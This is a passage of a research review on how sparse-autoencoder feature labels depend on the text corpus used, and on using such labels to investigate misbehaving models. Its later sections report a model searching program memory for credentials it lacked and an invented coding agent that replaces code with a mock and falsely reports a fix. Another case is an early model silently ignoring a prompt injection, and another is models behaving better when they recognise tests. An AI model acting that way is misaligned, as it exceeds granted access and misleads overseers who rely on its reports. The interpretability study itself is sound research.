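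The BERTScore software can rescale its results so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. An example in its documentation, *bert-score 0.3.13*, turns a raw score of 0.959 into 0.759. If *b* is the raw score for unrelated sentences, then

$$\frac{0.959-b}{1-b}=0.759 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b\approx 0.83$$

The last column of the table applies this baseline to the labels. Pythia again comes first.

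| What changed | Cosine | BERTScore, raw | BERTScore, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Examples from the same corpus | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.25, 0.20 |
| Explainer | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.11, 0.06 |
| Corpus | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.08, 0.01 |

By this measure, labels for the same feature from different corpora are barely more alike than unrelated sentences. They are also less alike than labels from two redraws, which suggests that the corpus affects the label more than the choice of examples within it. However, this comparison favors the redraws too, because they share a pool of 100 excerpts.

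The label differences don't show that nearly every feature changes its meaning. Two explainers that read the same excerpts produced labels almost as different as those from two corpora, partly because GPT-4o mini tends to write longer labels. BERTScore evidently can't distinguish a change in meaning from a change in wording. The missing baseline would be easy to calculate by comparing the labels of different features on the same corpus.

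### Why an earlier study found little effect

Paulo and colleagues found that it matters little whether the examples come from the SAE's own training data. They labelled features of the large Gemma 2 9B SAE on RedPajama-v2 and on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training text. The median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama-v2, with the middle half of scores between 0.63 and 0.85. On the Pile, the median was 0.76, with the middle half between 0.67 and 0.85.

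Paulo and colleagues kept the SAE the same and changed only the corpus they searched, which is also what *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied. That paper, however, treats their result as one about the text used for training rather than evaluation.

Paulo and colleagues compared medians, and the ETH Zürich group also found steady averages, so their results are compatible. Medians of 0.74 and 0.76 could occur whether every feature kept its score or the features swapped scores at random. The choice of corpus therefore matters fairly little when judging whether an SAE is interpretable overall, but it does matter to anyone relying on the label of one particular feature.

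Paulo and colleagues' procedure would work well for measuring how much individual features' scores change between corpora. They scored each label on 200 excerpts instead of 20, which should reduce the sampling noise by a factor of about √10, or three. They would only need to compare each feature's scores on the two corpora.

Both studies also leave out the features that depend most on the corpus, since a feature that never fires can't get a label or a score. In the large Gemma SAE, 15% of features never fired on RedPajama-v2, which leaves roughly 20,000 per layer without a label. On the Pile, 1% never fired, or about 1,300 per layer. Another 15% fired fewer than 200 times on the Pile, half the share on RedPajama-v2. The medians cover only the active features, which Paulo and colleagues describe as about equally interpretable on both corpora.

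In van der Ben and colleagues' much smaller samples, 258 of the 300 selected Pythia features fired on at least one corpus, but only 190 fired on all four. So about a quarter of the active features (68 of 258) had no label on at least one corpus. Only 121 had ten activating excerpts on every corpus. For the rest, the explainer sometimes had fewer than ten examples, which may also make scores unstable.

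### When the right label is known

None of these experiments can show that a label from one corpus is more accurate than a label from another, because nobody knows the features' correct labels. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* by building 54 artificial units with known labels, such as "related to math". Each unit measures how close a text's vector is to the vector of the unit's label, so it gives high values to texts about that subject.

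Their labelling method, called SASC, works in two stages:

1. It runs every three-word phrase in a corpus through the unit. GPT-3 then reads 30 phrases chosen at random from the top 50 and proposes five labels.
2. For each proposed label, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't. SASC keeps the label with the largest difference in average activation between the two groups.

The phrases came from a dataset on the unit's own subject in the standard test, and from one of the 54 datasets, chosen at random, in the restricted test. Singh and colleagues checked by hand whether the final label was essentially correct.

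| Method | Matching corpus | Random corpus | Noise added to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASC | 88% | 67% | 68% |
| First stage only | 75% | 54% | 46% |

With the wrong corpus, SASC's accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points, about as much as when Singh and colleagues added noise three times as large as the unit's normal variation. The second stage raised accuracy by 13 points on either corpus, so it didn't reduce the loss. That stage can only choose among the labels proposed in the first, and GPT-3 is unlikely to propose mathematics as a label if the phrases contain none.

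The two conditions are extremes, since a researcher would rarely have a corpus devoted to the unit's subject or choose one on a random subject. A broad web corpus might fall in between. However, the artificial units give every phrase a value based on its distance from the correct label, so even a corpus about sport can contain phrases slightly nearer to mathematics that help the explainer find the label. An SAE feature for mathematics would probably be at zero on nearly all of those phrases, which would give the explainer little or no evidence. For SAE features, the wrong corpus could therefore lower scores by more than 22 points.

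### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues were mainly concerned with papers that use scores to show that one SAE design is more interpretable than another. They compared three designs and found that design accounted for at most 2% of the variance they measured on Pythia and at most 15% on Apertus. The corpus accounted for between 23% and 60%, depending on the model and the score. This comparison may underestimate the effect of design, because features in different SAEs don't correspond to each other, so it could only detect differences in the overall distribution of scores. Still, a small difference between two published average scores is weak evidence for a better design if the papers used different texts.

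They propose a check to run before drawing such conclusions. A researcher repeats the whole evaluation several times, changing one factor each time. To pass, the scores need an ICC of at least 0.5 and the lists of top features need a lift of at least 2. By default, the factor is the draw of examples, because redrawing takes few resources and often caused the most instability. In their own corpus test, no score reached an ICC of 0.5 on either model, though detection and purity met the lift threshold for the top ten.

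The check applies only to scores, not labels. Feature 63699 would look stable because its simulation scores on the four corpora are all between 0.68 and 0.82, even though its labels range from headings to assembly language. Redrawing examples only from the Pile also doesn't show what would happen on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues call passing the check a minimum condition for comparing scores, not a guarantee that the scores are valid.

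They also list what a paper should report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, such as ten from the top 100
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

Some Neuronpedia entries already give the corpus, its size and the explainer, but a reader would still need the number of draws and a measure of stability. The list also has only one line for the corpus, but a paper that takes its examples from one corpus and tests the labels on another would have to report both.

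## Which methods make labels less dependent on the corpus?

Naming the corpus in a paper shows readers where the labels came from but doesn't make them more accurate. Searching several corpora separately and sampling across the activation range is an easy improvement, but the explainer still receives only text that somebody has already collected. Researchers have therefore tried generating text for each unit, testing labels on new text, writing several labels per unit, and examining how the unit affects the model's output.

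### Generating examples for one direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues call their text-writing model a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or MAEM. It started as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model they wanted to study, and went through two stages of training:

1. In supervised training, MAEM learned from 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. Half the directions were activations from web text, paired with the text that produced them. The rest were SAE directions, paired with top examples.
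2. In reinforcement learning, MAEM wrote eight texts for each direction. The original model read them, and MAEM's reward was higher the more closely the activations matched the direction.

For a direction **v** and a text *x*, the score is

$$s(\mathbf{v},x)=\max_t\ \cos\big(\mathbf{v},\ \mathbf{h}_t(x)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t(x)$ is the original model's vector at token *t*. The reward used only the last 16 tokens and included a small penalty for length. Nobody needs to know what a direction means to calculate this score, and anyone can check a text by running it through the original model.

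This method addresses the risk that a sample lacks the text that activates a unit most. The test used 512 features from an SAE that MAEM hadn't seen in training. The best of eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time, and the best of 64 did so 94% of the time. The best text activated it more strongly than anything in the 10-million-token corpus about 30% of the time with eight texts and 46% of the time with 64.

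MAEM was least reliable on rare features, for which a fixed corpus also has the fewest examples. For the rarest quarter of the features, the best of eight texts activated the feature only 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% in each of the other quarters. MAEM also failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables, but only 0.1% of those related to topics.

A second test used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built each vector from 48 texts with a known concept and 48 without it, so they knew the correct answer. A language model read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten candidates. It was right for 96% of 334 concepts when it read MAEM's texts and for 61% when it read the best matches from the corpus. MAEM did less well on concepts from code (70%) and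 mathematics (42%), but still better than corpus search. For the concept of structured lists, all 64 of MAEM's texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the language model based its choice on the content.

Searching a larger corpus doesn't always match MAEM's results. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained small additions to the model that made it write unrelated words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Given the direction that produces the words, MAEM included at least one of them in 85% of its texts. Among the excerpts found by corpus search, about 3% included one when the corpus had 1.25 million short excerpts, and 2% when it had 10 million. However, when the trigger was a three-digit code, MAEM never wrote the code from the direction that detects it, while 5% of the excerpts found by corpus search contained it.

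### Why stronger examples led to worse labels

If MAEM finds stronger examples, an explainer might write better labels from them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write labels from either 16 MAEM texts or 16 top examples from the corpus. Claude then used each label to classify 20 activating and 20 non-activating excerpts from other web text.

| Source of examples | Detection | Fuzzing | Activating excerpts recognised | Non-activating excerpts rejected |
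|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.81 | 0.78 | 71% | 91% |
| MAEM | 0.68 | 0.64 | 38% | 99% |

The labels from MAEM's texts were too narrow. One feature fires on words that report scientific findings, such as "identified" and "revealed". MAEM's strongest texts for it were nearly all versions of one sentence about an analysis that identified numerous known compounds, and Claude's label described that template. The corpus examples covered disease genes, a drug target and genetic variants, which led to a more general label about discoveries. The general label had a detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the label from MAEM's texts.

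The training objective probably explains much of this. It rewards MAEM for how well each text matches the direction, but not for making the eight texts different from each other. On a measure that roughly counts the distinct texts among eight, MAEM scored 2.2 and corpus search scored 2.9. Choosing the 16 most varied of MAEM's 64 texts raised the detection score only to 0.69, perhaps because all 64 covered the same part of what the feature responds to.

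Claude recognised the most strongly activating excerpts about 29 percentage points less often with labels from MAEM's texts than with labels from the corpus, so the problem isn't just that strong examples hide weak ones.

The setup of the comparison also favours the corpus examples. They were web text, like the test excerpts, and were nearly twice as long in total. Nobody ran the reverse test with MAEM's texts as the test items. The result is a good reason to prefer corpus examples for labels that people will use on ordinary web text, but it is weaker evidence about which label would work better on a kind of text that the corpus lacks.

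MAEM takes much less compute than scanning a corpus when studying a single direction, but not when labelling an entire SAE. It took 1.1 GPU-seconds to write 16 texts for one direction, while a scan of 320 million tokens took 49,200 GPU-seconds. But one scan can serve a whole SAE, so with 131,000 features it would take less than 0.4 GPU-seconds per feature, assuming the extra comparisons take little time. The MAEM figure also excludes the compute needed to train it.

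### Testing a label and revising it

An explainer can also write text to test its own label, as GPT-4 did when Bills and colleagues asked it for counterexamples. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer version of this test for SAE features. GPT-5 reads ten top examples and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature, receives the actual activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text.

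One feature in Qwen3-4B had a label about English contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a feature about locks in computer code, it wrote a sentence about a door lock, which didn't activate the feature. An explainer given only top examples can't rule out these broader labels, because all the examples are text that activates the feature.

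Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia-style labels, also written by GPT-5, for ten features in each of four layers of three models. On average, their labels scored 0.59 on whether text written from the label activates the feature, compared with 0.30 for the Neuronpedia-style labels. The gain was smaller for predicting activations on other text, from 0.64 to 0.71. The first score measures much the same thing as the agent's own tests, so the second is better evidence that the labels improved.

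In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't. One feature's first label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels all mentioned informal French, which the first had missed.

Each original label was ranked against up to four revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the benefit of revision, because one of four revisions would come first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good and ranked at random. That baseline would be lower if the revisions were near copies of one another. Comparing the original with only the final revision would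 be a fairer test.

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs similar experiments on image models. In the version used by *AnyBottle* (2026), the agent can look up top examples, generate pictures, edit them and measure the neuron's response. It has 25 rounds before it must answer. Editing is particularly useful because the agent can remove one object from a picture without changing the rest.

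But MAIA's labels were among the weaker ones in *Beyond Top Activations*. On the first run, MAIA failed to label about 10 of the 100 neurons in one model and 20 of the 100 in the other. Several other vision-language models couldn't run MAIA properly, partly because they failed to write working code.

These agents are good at removing mistakes from a label, but they usually start from top examples and may never test for a role unrelated to them. For example, an agent that has seen only questions about songs has little reason to try sentences that open with a date. This fits Singh and colleagues' experiment with artificial units, in which testing candidate labels didn't reduce the loss from using the wrong corpus.

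### Training the explainer on activations

An agent has to repeat its experiments for every feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used the results of such experiments to train the explainer instead. Their explainer receives a feature's direction and writes a label without reading any examples. The training works like this:

1. The explainer learns from existing Neuronpedia labels.
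2. It writes several labels for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts that fit each label, and the label's score is the highest activation that any of them produces.
3. The explainer learns to prefer the highest-scoring label to one with a clearly lower score.
4. The researchers repeat steps 2 and 3 with the improved explainer.

One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a Neuronpedia label about web development and programming instructions, but a text written from that label did not activate the feature. The new label named the programming language Dart and its core library. A text written from the new label produced an activation of 135.5, above the 80.6 that He and colleagues list as the feature's maximum.

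They tested two layers in each of three models. The table averages their scores for whether text written from a label activates the feature.

| Label writer | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Neuronpedia's default | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 |
| SAEExplainer | 49 |

Switching from GPT-4o mini to Claude accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. The remaining six points are still useful, especially because the trained explainer can label a new feature without another corpus search.

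However, the reward doesn't favour complete labels. If a feature fires on both apologies and DNA sequences, the label "apologies" can earn the full reward as long as one apology activates the feature strongly. The first stage also uses labels that came from top examples, so the explainer may learn to make some of the same omissions.

### Harder negatives

Better test text can reveal that a label is too broad, even without an agent. Most scores use random text as negative examples, but inactive excerpts that resemble the activating ones make harder negatives. Good candidates are the top examples of a similar feature that don't activate the feature being tested.

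Take the feature for "can't" and its label about all contractions ending in "n't". Suppose 5% of random inactive excerpts contain another such contraction. If the scorer follows the label exactly, it recognises every activating excerpt and rejects 95% of the others, for a detection score of

$$\frac{1+0.95}{2}=0.975$$

If half the inactive excerpts instead come from features for "won't" and "don't", the scorer wrongly accepts all of these and 5% of the rest. It then rejects only 47.5% of the inactive excerpts, and the score falls to about 0.74. The correct label scores 1 in both tests.

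De Schamphelaere and colleagues used another kind of hard negative when they compared labels from MAEM and the corpus. Half the inactive excerpts in their test were near misses, on which the feature's activation was just below its firing threshold. These were not very hard to reject. With the corpus labels, the scorer rejected 91% of all inactive excerpts, so it rejected at least about 82% of the near misses, even if every mistake was on one. A text can raise a feature's activation slightly without fitting its label, so near misses may be easier to reject than text that activates a similar feature.

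Harder negatives help with precision but not recall. They can show that "contractions" is too broad a label for a feature that fires on "can't", but not that the feature also fires on something unrelated. Scores from tests with different negatives also aren't comparable, even if both are called detection scores.

### Giving a unit several labels

If a unit has several unrelated roles, no amount of revision will make one short label accurate. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each unit five labels:

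1. Search the C4 web corpus and take 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and group the vectors into five clusters.
3. Have Gemini 1.5 Pro read the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and write a label for it.

Clustering the strongest 1% of sentences can recover roles that are missing from a pooled list of top examples. In the invented case of song questions, date openings and handed objects, the pooled top ten contained only song questions. If the pooled corpus had 100,000 sentences, the strongest 1% would include all 200 song questions, all 512 date openings and 288 sentences about handed objects, enough for a cluster of each. If it had 20,000 sentences, the strongest 1% would contain only song questions.

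Kopf and colleagues tested each label by generating text that fits it and measuring how well the unit's activation separated that text from ordinary text. A score of 0.5 means no separation. In GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues.

But scoring only the best of five labels gives PRISM an advantage over methods that produce one. When Kopf and colleagues gave units labels that belonged to other units, those labels scored 0.52 on average, but the best of five scored 0.65. PRISM's actual labels averaged 0.65, about the same as the older single labels. So PRISM often finds one label that fits well, but a user who reads all five can't assume that each describes a real role. On SAE features, even PRISM's best of five did no better than a competing method's single label.

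PRISM always produces five clusters, so a unit with only one role gets five similar labels. Kopf and colleagues measure the similarity between labels to estimate how many different things a unit responds to. They acknowledge that the labels still depend on the corpus, since clustering can't find a role that doesn't appear in C4.

*NeuronScope* groups descriptions of a neuron's top examples instead of grouping the examples themselves. GPT-4o writes long descriptions of the examples and splits them into single conditions, and a clustering program groups similar conditions. GPT-4o then revises one description from each group for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round and keeping the one that best predicts activations. This gave an average of about five descriptions per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B.

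The labels *NeuronScope* gives a neuron don't always describe separate roles. It replaced one neuron's single label, about US university towns, with three: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world. Each label is broader than the one before, so the three differ on how general the neuron is. Revision raised the correlation with real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, but the comparison was with the same method without revision, so it doesn't show whether splitting the label helped.

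### Describing what a unit does to the output

All these labels describe the text that activates a unit. A label can instead describe how an active unit changes the model's output, which largely avoids the search for activating text. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score tests such labels by strengthening a feature while the model generates text.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use the output to write the label as well. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, takes the direction **v** that a feature adds to the model's vectors and calculates

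$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token. The explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common. Like the promoted words on Neuronpedia, these tokens don't depend on the reference corpus.

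Their other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short random prompts. The explainer then reads the tokens whose scores changed most. This requires some text, but only about 1,000 tokens, and the text doesn't have to activate the feature on its own.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels in two ways. In the input test, a label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on five sentences that fit the label than on five that didn't. In the output test, a language model had to use the label to distinguish text written with the feature strengthened from text written with two other features strengthened. Labels from top examples generally did better on the input test, and labels from output tokens did better on the output test.

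Combining both kinds of evidence worked best. For Gemma 2, it improved results on both tests by 6–10% over the best single method. For example, one feature fires mainly on text about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would convey alone. In a manual comparison of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the two labels were similar for 41% and had no clear connection for 13%. For the rest, the labels described different aspects of the feature or differed in how general they were.

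Output tokens can also help with features that never fired in the search. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, based on the tokens and labels from their two methods. These prompts activated 62% of the features on the vectors between layers and 9% of those on the feed-forward layers' outputs. Most of the activated features needed only a start-of-text marker and one token. Firing on a single token without context is weak evidence of what a feature does in ordinary text.

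The method works less well in early layers, whose directions are further from the model's final output, and for features that are hard to express in words, such as those for a token's position. A label that describes a feature's effect on the output may also mislead someone who wants to know when the feature will fire.

### Costs and gains compared

The measured gains come from different tests, so they don't give a ranking.

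| Method | Cause of corpus dependence | Cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | The corpus lacks the strongest examples | Training one large model, then about a GPU-second per 16 texts | Concepts identified from steering vectors: 96%, against 61% for corpus search; detection score of labels fell from 0.81 to 0.68 |
| SAGE | Top examples don't show where a label stops applying | Several rounds of GPT-5 calls per feature | Prediction of activations: 0.64 to 0.71 |
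| SAEExplainer | The explainer gets no feedback on its labels | Training an explainer, then one short answer per feature | Score for activating text: 27 to 49, or 43 to 49 against Claude's labels |
| Harder negatives | Scoring text contains few near misses | Small if the activations are already stored | Shows up broad labels; no gain in label quality measured |
| PRISM | One role fills the top examples | Clustering 1,000 excerpts and writing five labels per unit | Separation score: 0.64 to 0.85 for the best of five, 0.65 for the average |
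| NeuronScope | One label has to cover several roles | Up to 40 candidate labels for each meaning | Correlation up by 0.05–0.10 from revision |
| VocabProj and TokenChange | Activating text varies or is missing | One matrix multiplication, or 32 short prompts | Results up by 6–10% when combined with top examples |

None of these studies appears to have measured corpus dependence directly. Researchers could do so by labeling the same features once using web pages and once using computer code, with and without a given method, and testing every label on both kinds of text. They would need to check whether the labels are accurate as well as whether the two agree. For example, VocabProj gives the same label whatever the reference corpus, but for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, only 71% of its labels passed the input test, compared with 86% of labels from top examples.

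## What goes wrong when a label is used to explain a model's misbehaviour?

After a model misbehaves, an investigator can look up the labels of the features that were active at the time. Those labels usually come from web pages or chats, but the failure may have happened while an agent was editing code and reading tool output. A feature may therefore have fired for a reason its label leaves out, and the investigator may blame something unrelated to the failure. The investigator may also miss a real cause. Karne found that features often fail to fire on familiar content in another language, so an inactive "deception" feature doesn't rule out deception.

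The way investigators pick features adds to the risk. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE averaged just under 300 active features per token, and at that rate a run of 10,000 tokens could contain nearly 3 million activations. An investigator who searches the labels of all the active features for words like "deception" or "manipulation" will probably find a few, whether or not anything went wrong.

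### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used labels to help explain a surprising failure. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that somebody who needed money quickly rob a bank.

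To find the features responsible, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and took these steps:

1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. They interpreted these ten from top examples in two corpora, WebText (web pages) and the LMSYS chat collection.

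The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, had different top examples in the two corpora. On web pages, they were mostly toxic remarks by morally questionable characters. In chats, they were jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), the answers to them, and passages that users had flagged as offensive. Web pages alone might have led to a label about villains, and chats alone to one about jailbreaks. A sarcasm feature was more consistent, with sarcastic reported speech on web pages and requests for sarcastic articles in chats.

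The "persona" part of the label goes furthest beyond the top examples, and Wang and colleagues tested it separately. They collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a language model pick out the jailbreaks that describe a transgressive character for the model to play. The feature's highest activation separated these from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second figure is more informative because the other jailbreaks are similar prompts that lack a persona.

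Steering with the feature made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the retrained models. These results don't depend on the label. The label matters for the explanation that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pretraining and that training on bad answers strengthened this tendency. This explanation has some support from outside the SAE, because a reasoning model that Wang and colleagues rewarded for insecure code mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

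Another of the ten features had the label "misc. fiction/narration", which gives almost no hint of why it would affect misalignment. Someone who searched for suspicious labels instead of measuring the features' effects would have missed this feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering previously aligned models with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the influential features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the features come from pretraining, but the search can't show what else activates them in chats or code.

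Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce and grade it automatically, and could compare the retrained model with the earlier version. Someone investigating one strange agent run may have none of these advantages.

### Feature labels in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes an investigation into whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests as artificial. Anthropic compared an early version with the final one and found that a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" had risen more than any other on two of four sets of misalignment tests. The label came from examples in an open-source dataset and from the words the feature promotes, which include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

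In one set of 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, it called the situation a test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed this feature and other directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Suppressing any of them made the model less likely to mention testing, and in some cases raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8 or 9%. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause them.

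But the label "fake or suspicious content" could describe a scenario that looks staged or one that contains fraud. If the feature helps the model notice wrongdoing, suppressing it could also lead to worse behaviour. Anthropic considered whether its directions mix awareness of tests with something about ethics, but thought this less likely, partly because the features' examples and promoted words don't suggest a connection with ethics. That argument relies on the examples reflecting what the feature does in the test scenarios, and the presence of "fraud" among the promoted words weakens it a little. The drop in remarks about testing is better evidence for Anthropic's interpretation.

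In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that an early version read search results that falsely described the closure of Anthropic's interpretability team, then answered as though it hadn't seen them. Features for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and for ignoring it were active, along with one labelled "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the results as an attack but also represented its silence as a kind of concealment.

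The evidence for the prompt injection part of this diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for concealment. The top examples for the prompt injection features were messages from users, but Anthropic also checked the relevant kind of text and found that the features fired on injections in tool calls and search results. For concealment, Anthropic had the model write analyses of the transcript from an outsider's point of view, and 12 of 30 mentioned that the omission could be uncooperative or deceptive. This shows that the model could describe the omission that way, but not that it did so while answering.

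The same system card describes a "fraud or deception" feature whose top examples were scams, often involving a false identity. It also fired when users asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call centre staff. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been checking whether the roleplay was deceptive, but can't rule out that it treated the roleplay itself as deception. The feature may instead respond to anyone taking on an identity. Scams might have been the strongest examples of this in the dataset, which would make the label too narrow. One could test this by comparing the feature's activation on honest roleplay with its activation on scams in which nobody pretends to be someone else.

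Anthropic used features on a larger scale to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set, and had Claude sort them into groups. It then discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This removes many false alarms that a label based on general text can produce.

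The labels didn't reliably predict how a feature would affect behaviour, though. In one episode, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials it didn't have, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature often made the model refuse to continue, when it should have increased the searching if the feature had been driving it. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

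### Looking for behaviour that researchers planted

In these cases, nobody knew the right diagnosis in advance. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, avoided this problem by training models to have known quirks. Some models recommended Italian dishes whenever the subject was food, and others mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military. For the SAE test, they used 12 versions of Gemma 3 1B, seven with the food quirk and five with the submarine quirk. The versions differed in how they had learned their quirk.

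They ran each model on a set of prompts, listed up to 150 features whose activation had risen most compared with the original model, and looked up their labels on Neuronpedia. A language model that knew the quirk judged whether each label was relevant to it. The score was the share of active features with relevant labels. To estimate how often labels would seem relevant by chance, they also had the judge that knew the submarine quirk score the food models, and the judge that knew the food quirk score the submarine models. They fitted a distribution to these scores and used its 95th percentile as the noise floor.

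On 50 prompts about general knowledge, only one of the 12 models was above the floor, with a score of 0.062 against 0.057. This could easily be luck. If each model had a 5% chance of exceeding the floor without any real signal, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46$$

With 20 prompts about food or military subjects that didn't mention Italian dishes or submarines, all five submarine models were now above the floor. None of the seven food models was above it on the first measure, and one was on a second measure, which weights features by activation. The labels could therefore help identify the submarine quirk, but only for someone who already knew to ask about the military. The floors are also imprecise, because each comes from only seven control scores.

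The comparison with the original model was essential. When Szablewski and colleagues counted all of the original Gemma's active features instead of the increases, it scored above the floor for both quirks on the same prompts. A list of active labels would therefore have suggested a submarine quirk in a model that had never learned one.

The labels may not have caused the poor result on general prompts. The quirks rarely appeared in answers to such prompts, and an SAE with only 16,384 features may not have had suitable ones. But the activations contained some information about the quirks. *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, led to the right quirk about 41% of the time on average when tested with unrelated prompts on the study's wider set of directly trained models.

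### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may not identify a particular feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand, and found only 235 different labels. Researchers had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns", and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

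McCann also measured how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. If *N* is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label *a*, the information in the label is

$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 9.50-2.85=6.65\ \text{bits}$$

The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85}\approx 7.2$).

An investigator usually knows which model and layer a feature comes from, which reduces the ambiguity. The 101 "plural nouns" features were in 18 places, but that still leaves an average of between five and six per place. The collection also covers many closely related grammatical features, so 82.1% may be too high for a general directory. McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often but didn't test this.

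The original researchers' notes show that some features labelled "plural nouns" were active mainly in algebra or scientific text, a detail the shared label leaves out. If several features labelled "deception" differ in the same way, one might cover scams and another false reports by software agents. Blaming "the deception feature" would then be ambiguous, and finding one of these features inactive would be little evidence about whether the others were active.

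Ordinary detection scores can't reveal this, because a label that fits two similar features can score well for both. McCann proposes a test much like the one with harder negatives. A scorer uses the label to distinguish texts that activate only the labelled feature from texts that activate only a similar feature. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this would take about 32 times as much computation as one detection score. McCann doesn't report results from this test.

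### How an investigation might proceed

In an invented example, a coding agent has to fix a bug that makes a test fail. Instead, it replaces part of the program with a mock (a stand-in that always gives the expected answer) and reports that it has fixed the bug. A feature labelled "deception" fires while the agent writes the report. The label came from chats about lies and scams.

To collect new top examples, the investigator searches several thousand logs from the same agent, including successful runs, and reads weaker examples as well as the strongest. If most of them are false reports, the label seems to hold for this kind of text. If most contain names like "mock", "dummy" or "fake", the feature may respond to stand-ins, and might have fired even if the agent had been open about what it did. If most show the agent reading about fraud, the feature may respond to the subject regardless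 of who is deceiving whom. The investigator should also count how often the feature fires in honest runs. If it fires in 90% of runs with a false report and 85% of honest ones, its activity in the failed run is hardly evidence of dishonesty. A model that generates activating text could supply examples that the logs lack.

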